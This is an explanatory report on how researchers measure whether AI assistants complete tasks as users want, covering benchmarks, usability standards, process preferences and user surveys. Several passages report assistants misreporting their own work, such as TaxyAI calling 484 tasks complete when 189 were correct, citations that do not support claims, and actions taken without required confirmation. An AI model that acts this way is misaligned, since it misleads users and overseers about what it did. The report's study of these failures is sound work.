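# Measuring whether AI assistants complete tasks the way their users want

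## Task success, satisfaction and preferences: the terms and one example

An AI assistant is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user, including by acting in software and on websites. For example, it can look for a flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay. Researchers and companies often call such systems agents. *Task success* means that the outcome meets a specification that someone fixed in advance. *Satisfaction* is the user's own rating, at a stated moment, of how well the assistant served them. The two often agree, but they can differ because people care about how a task gets done as well as the outcome, and because two people who make the same request may want different things.

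### What an assistant does with a task

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a feature of its paid plans, describes a typical routine. The user types the outcome they want, with the website, the relevant details and any constraints. ChatGPT then works in a browser on a remote computer, where it reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, and it can continue after the user closes their laptop. It pauses when it needs permission to visit a new website, a sign-in or an answer from the user. OpenAI also designed it to ask for confirmation before steps that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. The user should check the result before relying on it. Some tasks stop before there is a result to check. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports sites that blocked the login and a takeover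 screen that froze.

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally describes an assistant's work as a loop. At step t, the outside world is in a state s_t (the web page, the user's last message) and the assistant has an internal state h_t, which holds the context it has built up so far. The assistant uses both to select an action a_t. The world changes, the assistant updates its internal state, and the loop repeats until a stopping condition holds. The trajectory is the whole record, from s_0 to the final state s_T. Messages to the user count as actions too, so the trajectory includes both the question "Shall I pay?" and the click on the payment button.

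### How a checker decides

The *checker* is the program or rubric that decides task success. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, uses the simplest kind. Each task has an instruction for a simulated customer, which the assistant never sees, and a list of the database changes a correct assistant would make. Each instruction is written so that the company's policy allows only one outcome. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that outcome and checks whether the assistant's replies contain the necessary information. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1, so failing either check gives zero. In the airline tasks that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) takes from the successor benchmark, the final database must also exactly match the one from a reference run.

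Many tasks, such as comparing three museums, don't change a database that a program could check, but the answer can be judged with a rubric. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that poses the same web tasks on behalf of different simulated people, uses both kinds of checker. When the task is to change something on a site, a program reads the site's final state. For information tasks, a language model marks each requirement on a list as met or not, under strict conditions (a reported figure counts only if the assistant visited a page that shows it). The score is the share of requirements met, so three out of four gives 0.75. The grading model doesn't see the conversation with the user.

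There is a good reason for that last detail. A fixed specification makes results comparable. Two assistants that leave the same booking in the same database get the same score, regardless of who ran the test or how politely the assistants wrote. Li and colleagues can hold 74 tasks fixed, change only who asks, and attribute an average drop in the score to that change. If every user could redefine success, nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a worse assistant or a fussier user.

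However, the specification contains only what its author thought to include. *τ-bench* acknowledges, for example, that an assistant could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the company's policy, and still earn full marks.

### Ana and Ben

In an invented example of the same kind, an airline cancels the evening flight that Ana and Ben were both going to take. They each ask the same assistant, in the same words, to rebook them. For each, the assistant finds a seat on the next morning's flight, pays €180 with the saved card and reports the booking. The tickets are valid and identical. The checker gives both bookings full marks, although Ana wanted to approve the payment first and only Ben wanted the assistant to act without asking anything.

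Both trajectories end in the same state s_T, so a checker that reads only s_T must give them the same score. Ana's complaint is about an action missing from the middle of the trajectory.

To suit both Ana and Ben, a rule about asking for confirmation has to take the user into account. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the assistant to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. An assistant that follows this policy pleases Ana and irritates Ben, and a checker that enforced it would fail the run that Ben liked, even though the ticket is the same in every case.

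### What users can want

An *outcome preference* is about the result itself, such as an aisle seat, arrival before noon or a price limit. Checkers handle these well if somebody writes them into the specification. If Ana had said "nothing over €150", the €180 ticket would have been the wrong ticket for her.

A *process preference* is about how the assistant does the task: when it asks, when it acts alone, how much it explains, and how it handles errors. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these interaction preferences and point out that assistants can complete tasks correctly and still frustrate people through excessive confirmations or poor pacing. Companies already offer one such preference as a setting. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets users approve each action, have the system review its own actions and ask when needed, or skip all approvals. Ana would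 pick the first mode, and Ben would pick the last if he ignored the warnings. In *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google lists making a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes its assistant might make. Google also says the assistant may hand the final step of a payment over to the user. Ana would agree that such a purchase was a mistake, but Ben would find the handover a nuisance.

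Holding the result fixed and varying the process distinguishes a process preference from an outcome preference. If Ana would have said yes to this exact ticket, her low rating comes from the process alone. But if she wanted to see the payment because she suspected the fare would be too high, part of her apparent wish for control is a price limit she never mentioned. Real complaints will often mix the two kinds of preference, and a test can separate them only if its designers set out to do so.

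A *risk attitude* is how much expected gain a person will give up for certainty, or the reverse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses two diners to show why the term is needed. Nate and Kate both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as highly as dinner at restaurant B. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A, and both are sure of one at B. If a failed attempt counts as zero, trying A has the higher expected value for both of them, because half the value of A is still more than the value of B. Nate tries A, but Kate goes to B. To decide where to book for each of them, an assistant would need their risk attitudes as well as their tastes and the odds.

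Attitude to risk is usually measured by the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person or model values as much as a given gamble. Suppose the price of the replacement ticket has an even chance of falling by €100 before the evening and otherwise stays the same, and the seat is safe either way. Waiting then saves €50 on average. The airline also offers €40 off to anyone who pays now. If Ana's certainty equivalent for the gamble is €30, she should take the discount, and if Ben's is €50, he should wait. Ana is risk-averse because she values the gamble at €20 less than its average, while Ben is risk-neutral because he values it at its average. Someone who valued it at more than €50 would be risk-seeking. Both choices end with a valid ticket, so a checker that accepts any valid ticket would pass an assistant that paid at once for Ben and waited for Ana, even though each would prefer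 the opposite.

One person's preferences can also conflict. Say the morning flight has one seat left and Ana is in a meeting with her phone off. If the assistant waits for her approval, she may lose the seat, but if it buys the ticket, she can't approve the payment first. Knowing that she likes to approve payments isn't enough to decide what to do, because her choice here probably depends on how much she would lose either way. A *trade-off* is a choice like this, in which a user gives up some of one thing to get more of another, such as money for time or control for speed. Ben faces trade-offs too. He said he didn't want any questions, but he probably hadn't considered that the assistant might buy a €900 business-class seat.

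Ana's *stated preference* is what she says she wants, and her *revealed preference* is what her choices show she wants. The two can conflict. She may insist on approving every payment, then click "Allow" on each request within a second, and after a week switch the approvals off. She might never have cared much, or she might have come to trust the assistant, or she might be tired of clicking. Xu and colleagues note that stated preferences are highly informative but sparse, which is why developers so often infer the rest from behaviour.

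### Who rates, and when

Four kinds of rater can say how well an assistant served Ana.

- The real user is Ana herself. Only her rating is satisfaction in the strict sense, and the other three raters estimate it. She knows what she wanted even if nobody wrote it down. She is also slow and expensive to recruit, and she can't live through the same cancelled flight nine times to compare nine assistants.
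- A *simulated user* is a language model told to play a person with given traits, who makes requests, answers questions and may rate the result. Shah, Joho and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation Framework for Personalized and Trustworthy Agents*, describe it as a virtual persona with predefined attributes and preferences. A simulated Ana wants to approve payments because a researcher put that in her profile. In *PersonaCUABench* each profile has 37 attributes, and the same model that made the request rates the outcome in character.
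- A *model judge* is a language model that scores a record of the assistant's work from outside the conversation. The judges in *PrefIx* give scores from 1 to 5 on points such as the timing of the assistant's initiatives, with a justification and the specific turns that support it.
- An outside annotator is a person who does the same from the same kind of record. For *PersonaCUABench*, two annotators rated 990 outputs, and Li and colleagues compared those ratings with the automated ones.

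A judge or annotator who reads only the conversation will probably miss what went wrong for Ana, since she never mentioned the payment. Somebody has to give the rater her profile, and the rating is only as good as that profile. Li and colleagues say that ratings from simulated users cannot replace feedback from real ones.

When the user gives a rating also matters. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user first rates the assistant on delivery, when it sees the final answer and the browser tabs left open, as a customer would. It gives a score from 1 to 5, says whether it believes the assistant did what it asked, and adds a one-sentence reason. If the task was to change something on a website, the simulated user rates again after checking, when the researchers show it what actually changed. Information tasks get no second rating, because checking them would mean reading the cited pages.

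Ana might give a 4 on delivery because she is relieved to have a seat, then a 2 an hour later when she notices the charge on her card. Ben might give a 5 both times, or drop to a 1 if his ticket turns out to have the wrong surname. The first rating depends heavily on the assistant's own account of what it did, and the second on how carefully the user checks. Neither is the true rating, so a satisfaction score means little unless we know who gave it and when. Li and colleagues recorded both, and found completed tasks that left simulated users dissatisfied and failed tasks that the users thought were done.

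### The usability standard

The separation of success from satisfaction is much older than AI assistants. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for usability, ISO 9241-11, which is part 11 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018). That is the second edition, which replaced one from 1998; ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2023, and it remains current. It lists three separate parts of usability:

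- Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals".
- Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", and the typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials.
- Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

Task success is close to effectiveness, provided the specification matches the user's goals. Efficiency covers the minute Ana would spend approving a payment and the interruption Ben wants to avoid. Satisfaction in the standard is broader than a rating from 1 to 5, which is best treated as one measurement of it. ISO defines all three for specified users in a specified context, and treats usability as an outcome of use rather than an attribute of the product. The same assistant, working the same way on the same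 ticket, can therefore be more usable for Ben than for Ana.

The standard prescribes no evaluation method and does not say how much efficiency should count against satisfaction, so this report has to address earlier questions before it turns to measurement. It starts with evidence that task success and user satisfaction do not always match, then covers which process preferences to measure, how to find out what a particular user wants, risk attitudes, and how to weigh trade-offs. It then discusses tests with simulated users, ratings from real users, and cases in which a satisfied user got a bad deal.

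## Evidence that task success and satisfaction come apart

ISO defines effectiveness and satisfaction separately, but the two can still rise and fall together. If nearly every successful task left the user satisfied, a checker for task success would be enough. Usability researchers debated how closely the two are linked long before AI assistants could carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

Researchers usually express the link as a Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when two measures lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. One meta-analysis found an average correlation of only about 0.2 among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one measure that a linear relation with the other accounts for, here about 4%. On that evidence, task success tells a researcher almost nothing about satisfaction. *Correlations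 Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) disputes the meta-analysis. Its factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many measures, gave evidence of one general quality of usability with objective and subjective factors. A handbook chapter, *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), describes both results, with generally weak correlations in published studies and strong ones in a large set of industrial usability studies.

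Both results can be right if the link between task success and satisfaction depends on what people are trying to do. Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, found this for voice assistants of the Siri and Cortana generation. Completing the task mattered a great deal to users' satisfaction when they were making a phone call, but when they were planning a night out, satisfaction depended mainly on how much effort they had to spend. That makes sense, since a call either connects or doesn't, while many different evenings would be acceptable and the user mostly notices how hard it was to arrange one.

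### The same tasks for different people

The link between task success and satisfaction may also depend on the user, which *PersonaCUABench* varies. Li and colleagues took its 74 tasks from two existing benchmarks. In 38 tasks, the assistant gathers and reports information from live websites. In the other 36, it acts on replicas of real sites, for example by sending an email or booking a stay. The tasks cover 11 domains, each with four simulated users (44 in total): an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline.

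The language model that plays each person receives a profile and the task's original instruction, which the prompt describes as a checklist of what would fully satisfy that person. It writes the request in the person's own words and may leave things out or add conditions. The assistant sees only the dialogue but can ask up to five questions. As a baseline, each task also runs once with the original instruction passed on word for word. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each ran five versions of 74 tasks, which makes 370 runs per model and 3,330 in total.

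All the satisfaction figures from this benchmark are the simulated people's own ratings, and none of them comes from a real customer.

Average task success fell from 0.689 on the original requests to 0.441 on the personal ones, a relative drop of 36%. Every model's score fell by between 28% and 45%. This drop alone is not evidence about satisfaction, because the checker still grades the work against the original instruction. When a user asks for something slightly different, the score falls even if the assistant does what the user asked.

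The ratings are better evidence. Simulated people gave the top rating of 5 to 62.7% of the 646 runs that the checker considered fully successful, and a 3 or lower to 25.9%. For fully successful original requests, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of who is asking, because the model rates the original requests without a profile and so has no tight budget or short attention span to consider. The tasks that succeeded also differ between the two groups.

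Disagreement in the other direction was more common. Simulated people judged 56% of 800 failed action runs done on delivery, but only 27% once the researchers showed them what had changed on the site. Some of the drop came from users discovering that the assistant had misreported what it had done, but part of it comes from the way the second rating works. In 138 of the failed runs, the assistant had stopped because the person asked for a draft or a review, or wanted to finish the job themselves. The simulated people judged 62% of these done on delivery and only 7% done after checking, and their average rating dropped from 3.69 to 1.86. Nothing had gone wrong between the two ratings, but the simulated person still had the original instruction, which called for the offer or message to be sent, and could now see that it hadn't been. Li and colleagues therefore use the delivery rating to judge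 whether the assistant served the user, and treat the later one as a check against the original goal.

The ratings are loosely related to task success. When one successful and one failed action run are picked at random, the successful run has the higher delivery rating about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. After checking, this figure rises to 76%. For information tasks, the correlation between the rating and the score is 0.59.

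Task domains can even rank in opposite orders on success and satisfaction. On the original requests, assistants scored 0.84 on community tasks and 0.48 on productivity tasks, but average satisfaction was 3.36 for community and 4.49 for productivity. The community tasks are all requests for information, and the productivity tasks all involve changing something on a site. The order probably reverses because a reader can see gaps in an answer but can't tell from the message "your email has gone out" whether the email was sent.

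### Where the points went

Li and colleagues looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the original request did with the same task and model. In 59.9% of these runs, it was ordinary error, meaning the assistant worked on a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong. One practical user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the assistant suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The answer met three of the four requirements, but the user rated it 2 out of 5 because of the list of options.

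In another 17.1% of these runs, the assistant lost points only on requirements the person had never stated. One task named three businesses, but the older adult making the request asked only for a nearby gym. The assistant found a different gym, which satisfied the user but failed all of the task's requirements. The assistant rarely ignored something the person had said (2.1%).

The remaining 20.9% ended before the final step. In more than half of these (11.2% of all losing runs), the user had asked the assistant to stop there, and the checker failed it for doing so. That share is small because most losing runs are information tasks, which have no final button to press. Among the 343 losing action runs, the share is 40% (138 runs), which is the more relevant figure for evaluating an assistant that books and pays.

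These percentages count runs, so a report that lost a tenth of its score counts as much as a booking that lost all of it. The distinction between "said but done wrong" and "never said" is also uncertain, because it depends on a language model's labels for what the person had mentioned. Human annotators agreed with those labels less reliably than with the labels for whether the assistant had met a requirement. Careless role-play does not seem to explain the drop in success, since excluding the 11.1% of runs in which the simulated people contradicted their profiles changes the average loss only from 0.248 to 0.249. With GPT-6 Astra, neither showing the assistant the profile nor making it ask a question closed the gap.

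The four groups differed in how often the assistant succeeded for them, and also in how they rated success.

| Who asked | Task success | Satisfaction on delivery (1–5) | Top rating when fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.689 | 4.04 | 84.1% |
| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 | 57.1% |
| Practical user | 0.445 | 3.33 | 54.9% |
| Young adult | 0.414 | 3.42 | 76.3% |
| Older adult | 0.402 | 3.10 | 64.0% |

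The young adults had lower task success than the practical users but were more satisfied. The experts had the highest task success of the four groups, yet gave the top rating to only 57.1% of their fully successful runs. Experts rarely left out a requirement, and unstated requirements explain only 6.2% of their losing runs, against 22.9% for older adults. But they often wanted to do the last step themselves, and stops on request make up 20.2% of their losing runs, against 3.5% for young adults. In the productivity domain, the experts' task success was 0.31, below the 0.48 of the original requests, while their average satisfaction was slightly higher, at 4.59 against 4.49. Li and colleagues warn that the profiles may encode stereotypes and caution against generalising these differences to real populations.

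One hiring task shows how hard it is to score an assistant that stops before the final step. A simulated older adult wants to hire someone on a replica of a freelancing site and adds a condition missing from the original instruction, that the assistant confirm a fixed price before sending anything. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed the job and the candidate, filled in an offer for $1,800, left it unsent and said so. MiniMax M3 also stopped before sending the offer. The checker failed both because neither had sent it, while the simulated user gave MiniMax a 5 and DeepSeek a 2.

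The checker's score of zero doesn't reflect that both assistants respected the condition. The user's rating of 2 is also understandable, since this person wanted to hire someone and nobody had been hired by the end of the run. Either assistant could have asked mid-task, "The price is $1,800, shall I send it?" and sent the offer after a yes, which might have satisfied both the checker and the user. It is less clear why one assistant got a 5 for stopping and the other got a 2. Perhaps one explained itself better, or the simulated person would give a different rating each time.

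### Ratings from real people

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States. Each talked for ten minutes with one of seven voice models and then rated it from 1 to 6. In 284 of these conversations, the model had to operate software in a simulated environment by calling functions, for example to book a flight or change a calendar. A program recorded what share of the required steps the model completed.

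| Model | Steps completed | Overall satisfaction (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 67.7% | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 55.7% | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.50 |

Gan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between progress and satisfaction, which is strong by the usual conventions, although they say the two correlate "only moderately." This is a correlation across models, and readers can reproduce it from the seven pairs of averages in the table. With only seven points the estimate is imprecise, and the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.98.

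Task progress and satisfaction rank three of the 21 pairs of models in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer steps than GPT-4o-mini but got a higher rating, and Qwen3-Omni completed fewer steps than GPT-4o-mini-audio and Voxtral but got a higher rating than both. A straight line through the seven points rises by about half a point of satisfaction for every ten percentage points of progress, and the models typically sit about 0.4 points above or below it. GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 19 percentage points more than Qwen3-Omni, so the line predicts a rating about 0.9 points higher. But its actual rating is almost half a point below the line and Qwen3-Omni's is 0.7 above, so Qwen3-Omni is rated higher. The overall correlation is still strong because the best and worst models are far apart on both measures.

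The evidence for the reversals is weaker than it looks in the table. Each average comes from only 35 to 45 conversations, and none of the three pairs has differences in both progress and satisfaction that are large compared with their standard errors. For example, Qwen3-Omni does seem to have completed less than GPT-4o-mini-audio, but the difference in satisfaction between 3.73 and 3.52 could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that 19 points of extra progress brought no detectable gain in satisfaction.

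A correlation across models also can't show whether the users whose tasks succeeded were the satisfied ones. Suppose one assistant completes the tasks of eight users in ten and all ten rate it 5, while another completes four in ten and all ten rate it 3. Success and satisfaction are perfectly correlated across the two assistants, even though each assistant's users gave the same rating whether or not their own task succeeded.

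The study's other correlations are weaker across individual conversations than across model averages. Participants also rated how effectively the assistant had helped with the task, and this rating has a correlation of 0.96 with overall satisfaction across the seven models but 0.78 across the 776 conversations. For how natural the conversation felt, the correlation drops from 0.97 to 0.63. Gan and colleagues don't report a conversation-level correlation for the steps actually completed, which would show how closely success and satisfaction are related for individual people. Participants also had unusually good reasons to care about success. A panel on the screen tracked the assistant's progress during the function-calling tasks, and people earned an extra dollar for completing the task they were given. Ordinary users have neither, so their ratings may follow actual success less closely.

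Of the 741 people who left written feedback, on all kinds of conversation, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. A language model sorted their complaints into categories. The most common complaint was a robotic or unnatural way of speaking, at 42.8%. Failure to carry out the task came up in 23.7%, overlong answers in 17.2%, and missing confirmations or progress updates in 6.9%. Yet of the four specific ratings, naturalness correlated least with overall satisfaction, and task effectiveness correlated most. Only 0.6% complained of unintended or premature actions, but nobody in this study could lose real money, so the low figure offers little reassurance to somebody like Ana.

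All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best completed about two thirds of the steps. With failure that common, it isn't surprising that success explained much of the difference between models. As assistants fail less often, how they do the task will probably explain more of that difference.

### The case for scoring only the work

There is a reasonable case for measuring only task success. Most of the losing runs in *PersonaCUABench* were plain mistakes, and success and satisfaction would rank the seven voice models in nearly the same order. Users can also be pleased with bad work. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure "satisfactory task completion", defined as observable properties of the finished work, and explicitly excludes "a user's subjective satisfaction or unexpressed preferences".

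The benchmark's 77 tasks are everyday requests, such as finding a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. Many bags would do, and prices change, so the benchmark sets the criteria in advance but not the answer. A program tests what it can compute, such as totals and file formats. A second step compares the assistant's factual claims with the web pages it cites. A language model then uses these findings to score each part of the work from 1 to 5 against written descriptions of poor, partial and full performance. A task passes if the weighted total reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing 54.55% of tasks. Across all 23 combinations of model and software, 32.30% of runs passed.

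This approach is repeatable. When Huang and colleagues had the same 77 outputs scored five times, the totals stayed between 85.52% and 86.26%. The scoring model also agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The date of scoring still matters, because the web changes. In a separate test, the average score for a fixed set of outputs fell from 68.98% to 61.42% when they were scored 30 days later.

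The method also catches faults that a satisfied user would miss. Among four of the strongest configurations, the most common research fault was a claim that its source did not fully support. When a bookshop asked for sourced ideas to grow its newsletter, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a referral scheme with rewards ranging from a shoutout to store credit. The page it cited supported only the shoutout. A bookseller who liked the idea would have had little reason to open the link and would probably have rated the response highly.

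Although unexpressed preferences are excluded, the criteria do include needs that any sensible user would have without stating them. For example, one user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out to holidaymakers, and asks for a quick check of the market. If local rules forbid short-term rentals of whole homes, the state of the market is irrelevant. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but lost points because it didn't look up the rules. The strongest configurations received 16.5 deductions per 100 scored parts for missing needs of this kind, and a group of cheaper configurations received 22.3.

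Anyone making this request would need the assistant to check the rental rules, but Ana's wish to approve payments doesn't follow from the request. By design, the criteria don't prescribe a workflow, so the score leaves her wish out. The criteria also set how much each part of the work counts, so the same work gets the same score whether the user wanted one good recommendation or a thorough comparison. A pass rate of 54.55% is therefore not an estimate of how many users would be satisfied.

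Huang and colleagues can keep the request and the criteria consistent because the benchmark's curators control both. Real users write their own requests, and some will add a condition like the older adult's fixed price. Unless somebody updates the criteria to match those conditions, the checker will keep giving failing grades to assistants that did what the user asked.

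## Choosing which process preferences to measure

Ana wanted to approve the payment and Ben didn't. To score assistants on that difference, a researcher has to name what the two disagree about, list the forms the preference can take, and describe the observable behavior that would satisfy each one. People also differ in many ways that don't need to be measured, so the researcher needs reasons for leaving most of them out.

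### The PrefIx list

Li and colleagues' list of process preferences for *PrefIx* has 14 attributes in four groups. Each attribute has two or three settings, for a total of 31. A "tool" here is any program the assistant can call, such as a fare search or a payment service.

| Group | Attribute | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Choice of tool | Explain it; mention it; stay silent |
| Transparency | Values the assistant fills in | Show them with reasons; show the main ones; hide them |
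| Transparency | Sources | Cite them; leave them out unless asked |
| Pace and flow | Confirmation | Each action; in batches; silent |
| Pace and flow | Presentation | Short and linear; summary first, details on demand |
| Pace and flow | Missing information | Ask for everything at once; ask step by step |
| Pace and flow | Ambiguity | Clear it all up at once; clear it up step by step |
| Pace and flow | Independent steps | In parallel; one after another |
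| Initiative | Initiative | Proactive; reactive |
| Initiative | Options tried | Pick the best one; run several and compare |
| Handling of errors | After a failure | Stop; continue with the rest |
| Handling of errors | Switching tools | Automatically; only with approval |
| Handling of errors | Retrying | Silently; tell the user and ask first |
| Handling of errors | Explaining a failure | Briefly; with the cause |

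Li and colleagues did not survey users to make this list, so it is a set of candidates. Its main strength is that it links preferences to actions. A checker can easily find a payment in the trajectory, but it may miss a question buried in a paragraph of chat. *PrefIx* therefore makes the assistant send certain messages through tools too, so they appear in the trajectory alongside bookings and payments. Ten of these message tools only inform the user and don't interrupt the work. The other three stop the work until the user answers: one requests confirmation, one asks for missing information, and one resolves an ambiguity.

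For each setting, the benchmark lists the expected calls in order. With confirmation, for example, the task might need two actions, reserving a seat (A) and paying for it (B).

- Each action: the user puts safety first and wants to confirm every step. The expected order is ask, A, ask, B.
- In batches: the user wants one confirmation for a group of related actions. The expected order is ask, A, B.
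- Silent: the user wants speed and no questions. The expected order is A, B.

If the task needs only one action, the expected behaviour is the same under the first two settings, and *PrefIx* leaves the batch sequence empty. The benchmark's instructions to the assistant also include a mistaken example of batch confirmation, which starts with a notice instead of a question. The notice tool doesn't wait for an answer, so an assistant that copied the example would tell Ana about the payment while making it.

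Initiative is harder to score because the expected sequence, A, is the same whether the user is proactive or reactive. A proactive user wants the assistant to act within the scope of the task without being prompted and criticises hesitation, while a reactive user wants it to wait for an explicit go-ahead and objects to premature actions. The scorer therefore also has to read what the user said before A. If Ben writes only "my evening flight has been cancelled", a proactive assistant books another one, while a reactive assistant proposes one and waits. A better expected sequence for the reactive setting would be proposal, go-ahead, A.

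Error retry applies when an action fails. Under the silent setting, the assistant tries again by itself and tells the user only if the failures persist, so the sequence is "A fails, A again". Under the other setting, which *PrefIx* calls escalation, the user wants to hear about the error and confirm before another attempt. But the listed sequence is "A fails, failure notice, A again", which leaves out the confirmation. An assistant could match it by announcing the failure and retrying a second later, without waiting for the user to confirm. This matters a lot with payments, because a payment that seemed to fail may have gone through, and a retry could charge Ana twice.

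*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, rewrites the 14 attributes for assistants that serve one person for months. It defines three levels of autonomy by the kind of action involved. At every level, the assistant may look things up without asking. At the lowest level, it asks before writing a draft, changing a record or taking an outward action, such as sending a message. At the middle level, it asks only before important changes to records and before outward actions. At the highest level, it does everything without asking and reports afterwards. Someone still has to decide which changes are important, but scorers would probably agree more often on whether a payment is an outward action than on whether it was "within scope".

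### What people say they want

A list of settings doesn't show how many people hold each preference. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance, work and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, which gave 2,601 ratings.

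The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4). Other questions covered trust, how much the person and the AI would need to collaborate, how far the AI should take the lead, expected savings, privacy, and whether life would become less fulfilling. In 16.0% of ratings people wanted the AI to do nothing, and in 15.0% they wanted it to do everything. The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

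Preferences varied a good deal around the averages. For personal finance, people wanted the AI to do everything in 17.0% of ratings and nothing in 18.7%. Some of that split may come from differences among the five finance scenarios rather than among people, since each person saw only one. Still, an assistant with a single policy for handling money would probably displease a lot of users.

Wheeler and colleagues then fitted a regression that accounts for the relation among each person's nine ratings and adjusts for the area of life, demographics and experience with AI. Each coefficient below is the difference in the 0–4 answer associated with a one-point increase in the predictor or, for previous use, with having used AI for the task.

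| Predictor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting the AI to lead | 0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Previous use of AI for the same task | 0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expected savings | 0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry about a less fulfilling life | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Collaboration needed | 0.012 | −0.028 to 0.051 |
| Privacy concern | 0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

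These are associations, so they don't show that raising trust would make people delegate more. Privacy may also still matter, despite its result. If privacy worries make people trust the AI less, adding privacy to a model that already includes trust will explain little more.

People who thought a task needed a lot of collaboration did not want the AI to do noticeably less of the work, once the statistical model had accounted for the other factors. Wheeler and colleagues therefore suggest measuring four things separately: how much of the work the AI does, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has authority over consequential steps. Ana, for example, wants the assistant to do all the work but wants to make one decision herself. A single scale from manual to automatic would put her somewhere in the middle and miss this distinction.

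Wheeler and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "bounded autonomy" and present it as a recurring preference, based on 2,156 written answers from people who wanted at least some AI involvement. In 66.2% of the answers, people asked for help or collaboration, in 48.0% they asked the AI to do the task for them, and in 25.6% they asked for both. One person wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

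However, people explicitly kept review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the answers, which is weak evidence of a general preference. The figure may be an underestimate, because the question asked how the AI should do the task and didn't mention approval. Someone who assumes that any sensible assistant asks before it pays might not think to write that down. Asking about approval directly would be a better test.

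In the written answers, one participant also wanted the assistant to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had done so. Proof of completion is missing from the *PrefIx* list, and it is a good candidate to add because the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* often believed that failed actions had succeeded.

The evidence from paid work is similar. According to Wheeler and colleagues, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) audited 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. Developers who consider only what AI can safely do alone will therefore often misjudge what users want.

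### What happens when people use such assistants

Keeping control costs nothing in a survey, but in real use somebody has to read and answer each request. In their appendix, Li and colleagues review several studies that show the difference. Adam and colleagues (2024) used written scenarios and found that people were more willing to accept an AI's help when they kept the final approval. He and colleagues (2025) had people approve each action of a working assistant, which raised the effort they felt and left their trust unchanged. (Wheeler and colleagues, citing the same study, say that involvement did shape trust, so the second result needs some caution.)

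Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an option between full autonomy and asking about every message. Their assistant posted messages in a group chat on the user's behalf. Users trusted it more, and felt more in control of their personal information, when it held only sensitive messages for approval than when it asked about every message. Trust did not differ between full autonomy and asking about every message. The benefit of holding sensitive messages depended on how much personal information the assistant used.

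This suggests that a measure should record which actions the assistant asks about, as well as how many questions it asks. The three confirmation settings in *PrefIx* can't express "ask me only about sensitive actions", but the middle level of autonomy in *Why Bother Me Again?* comes close. That level would suit Ana, who never said she wanted to approve the fare search.

Users sometimes don't know there was a choice to make. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people an existing assistant, TaxyAI, to use for a week. It reported 484 feasible tasks as completed, but only 189 were correct. In 182 of the others, the request had left something open and the assistant had decided it without asking. When one person wanted the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, it picked one of several at the same price and didn't mention that the flavours and ratings differed.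 In interviews about a sample of tasks, participants had rarely realised they had a choice.

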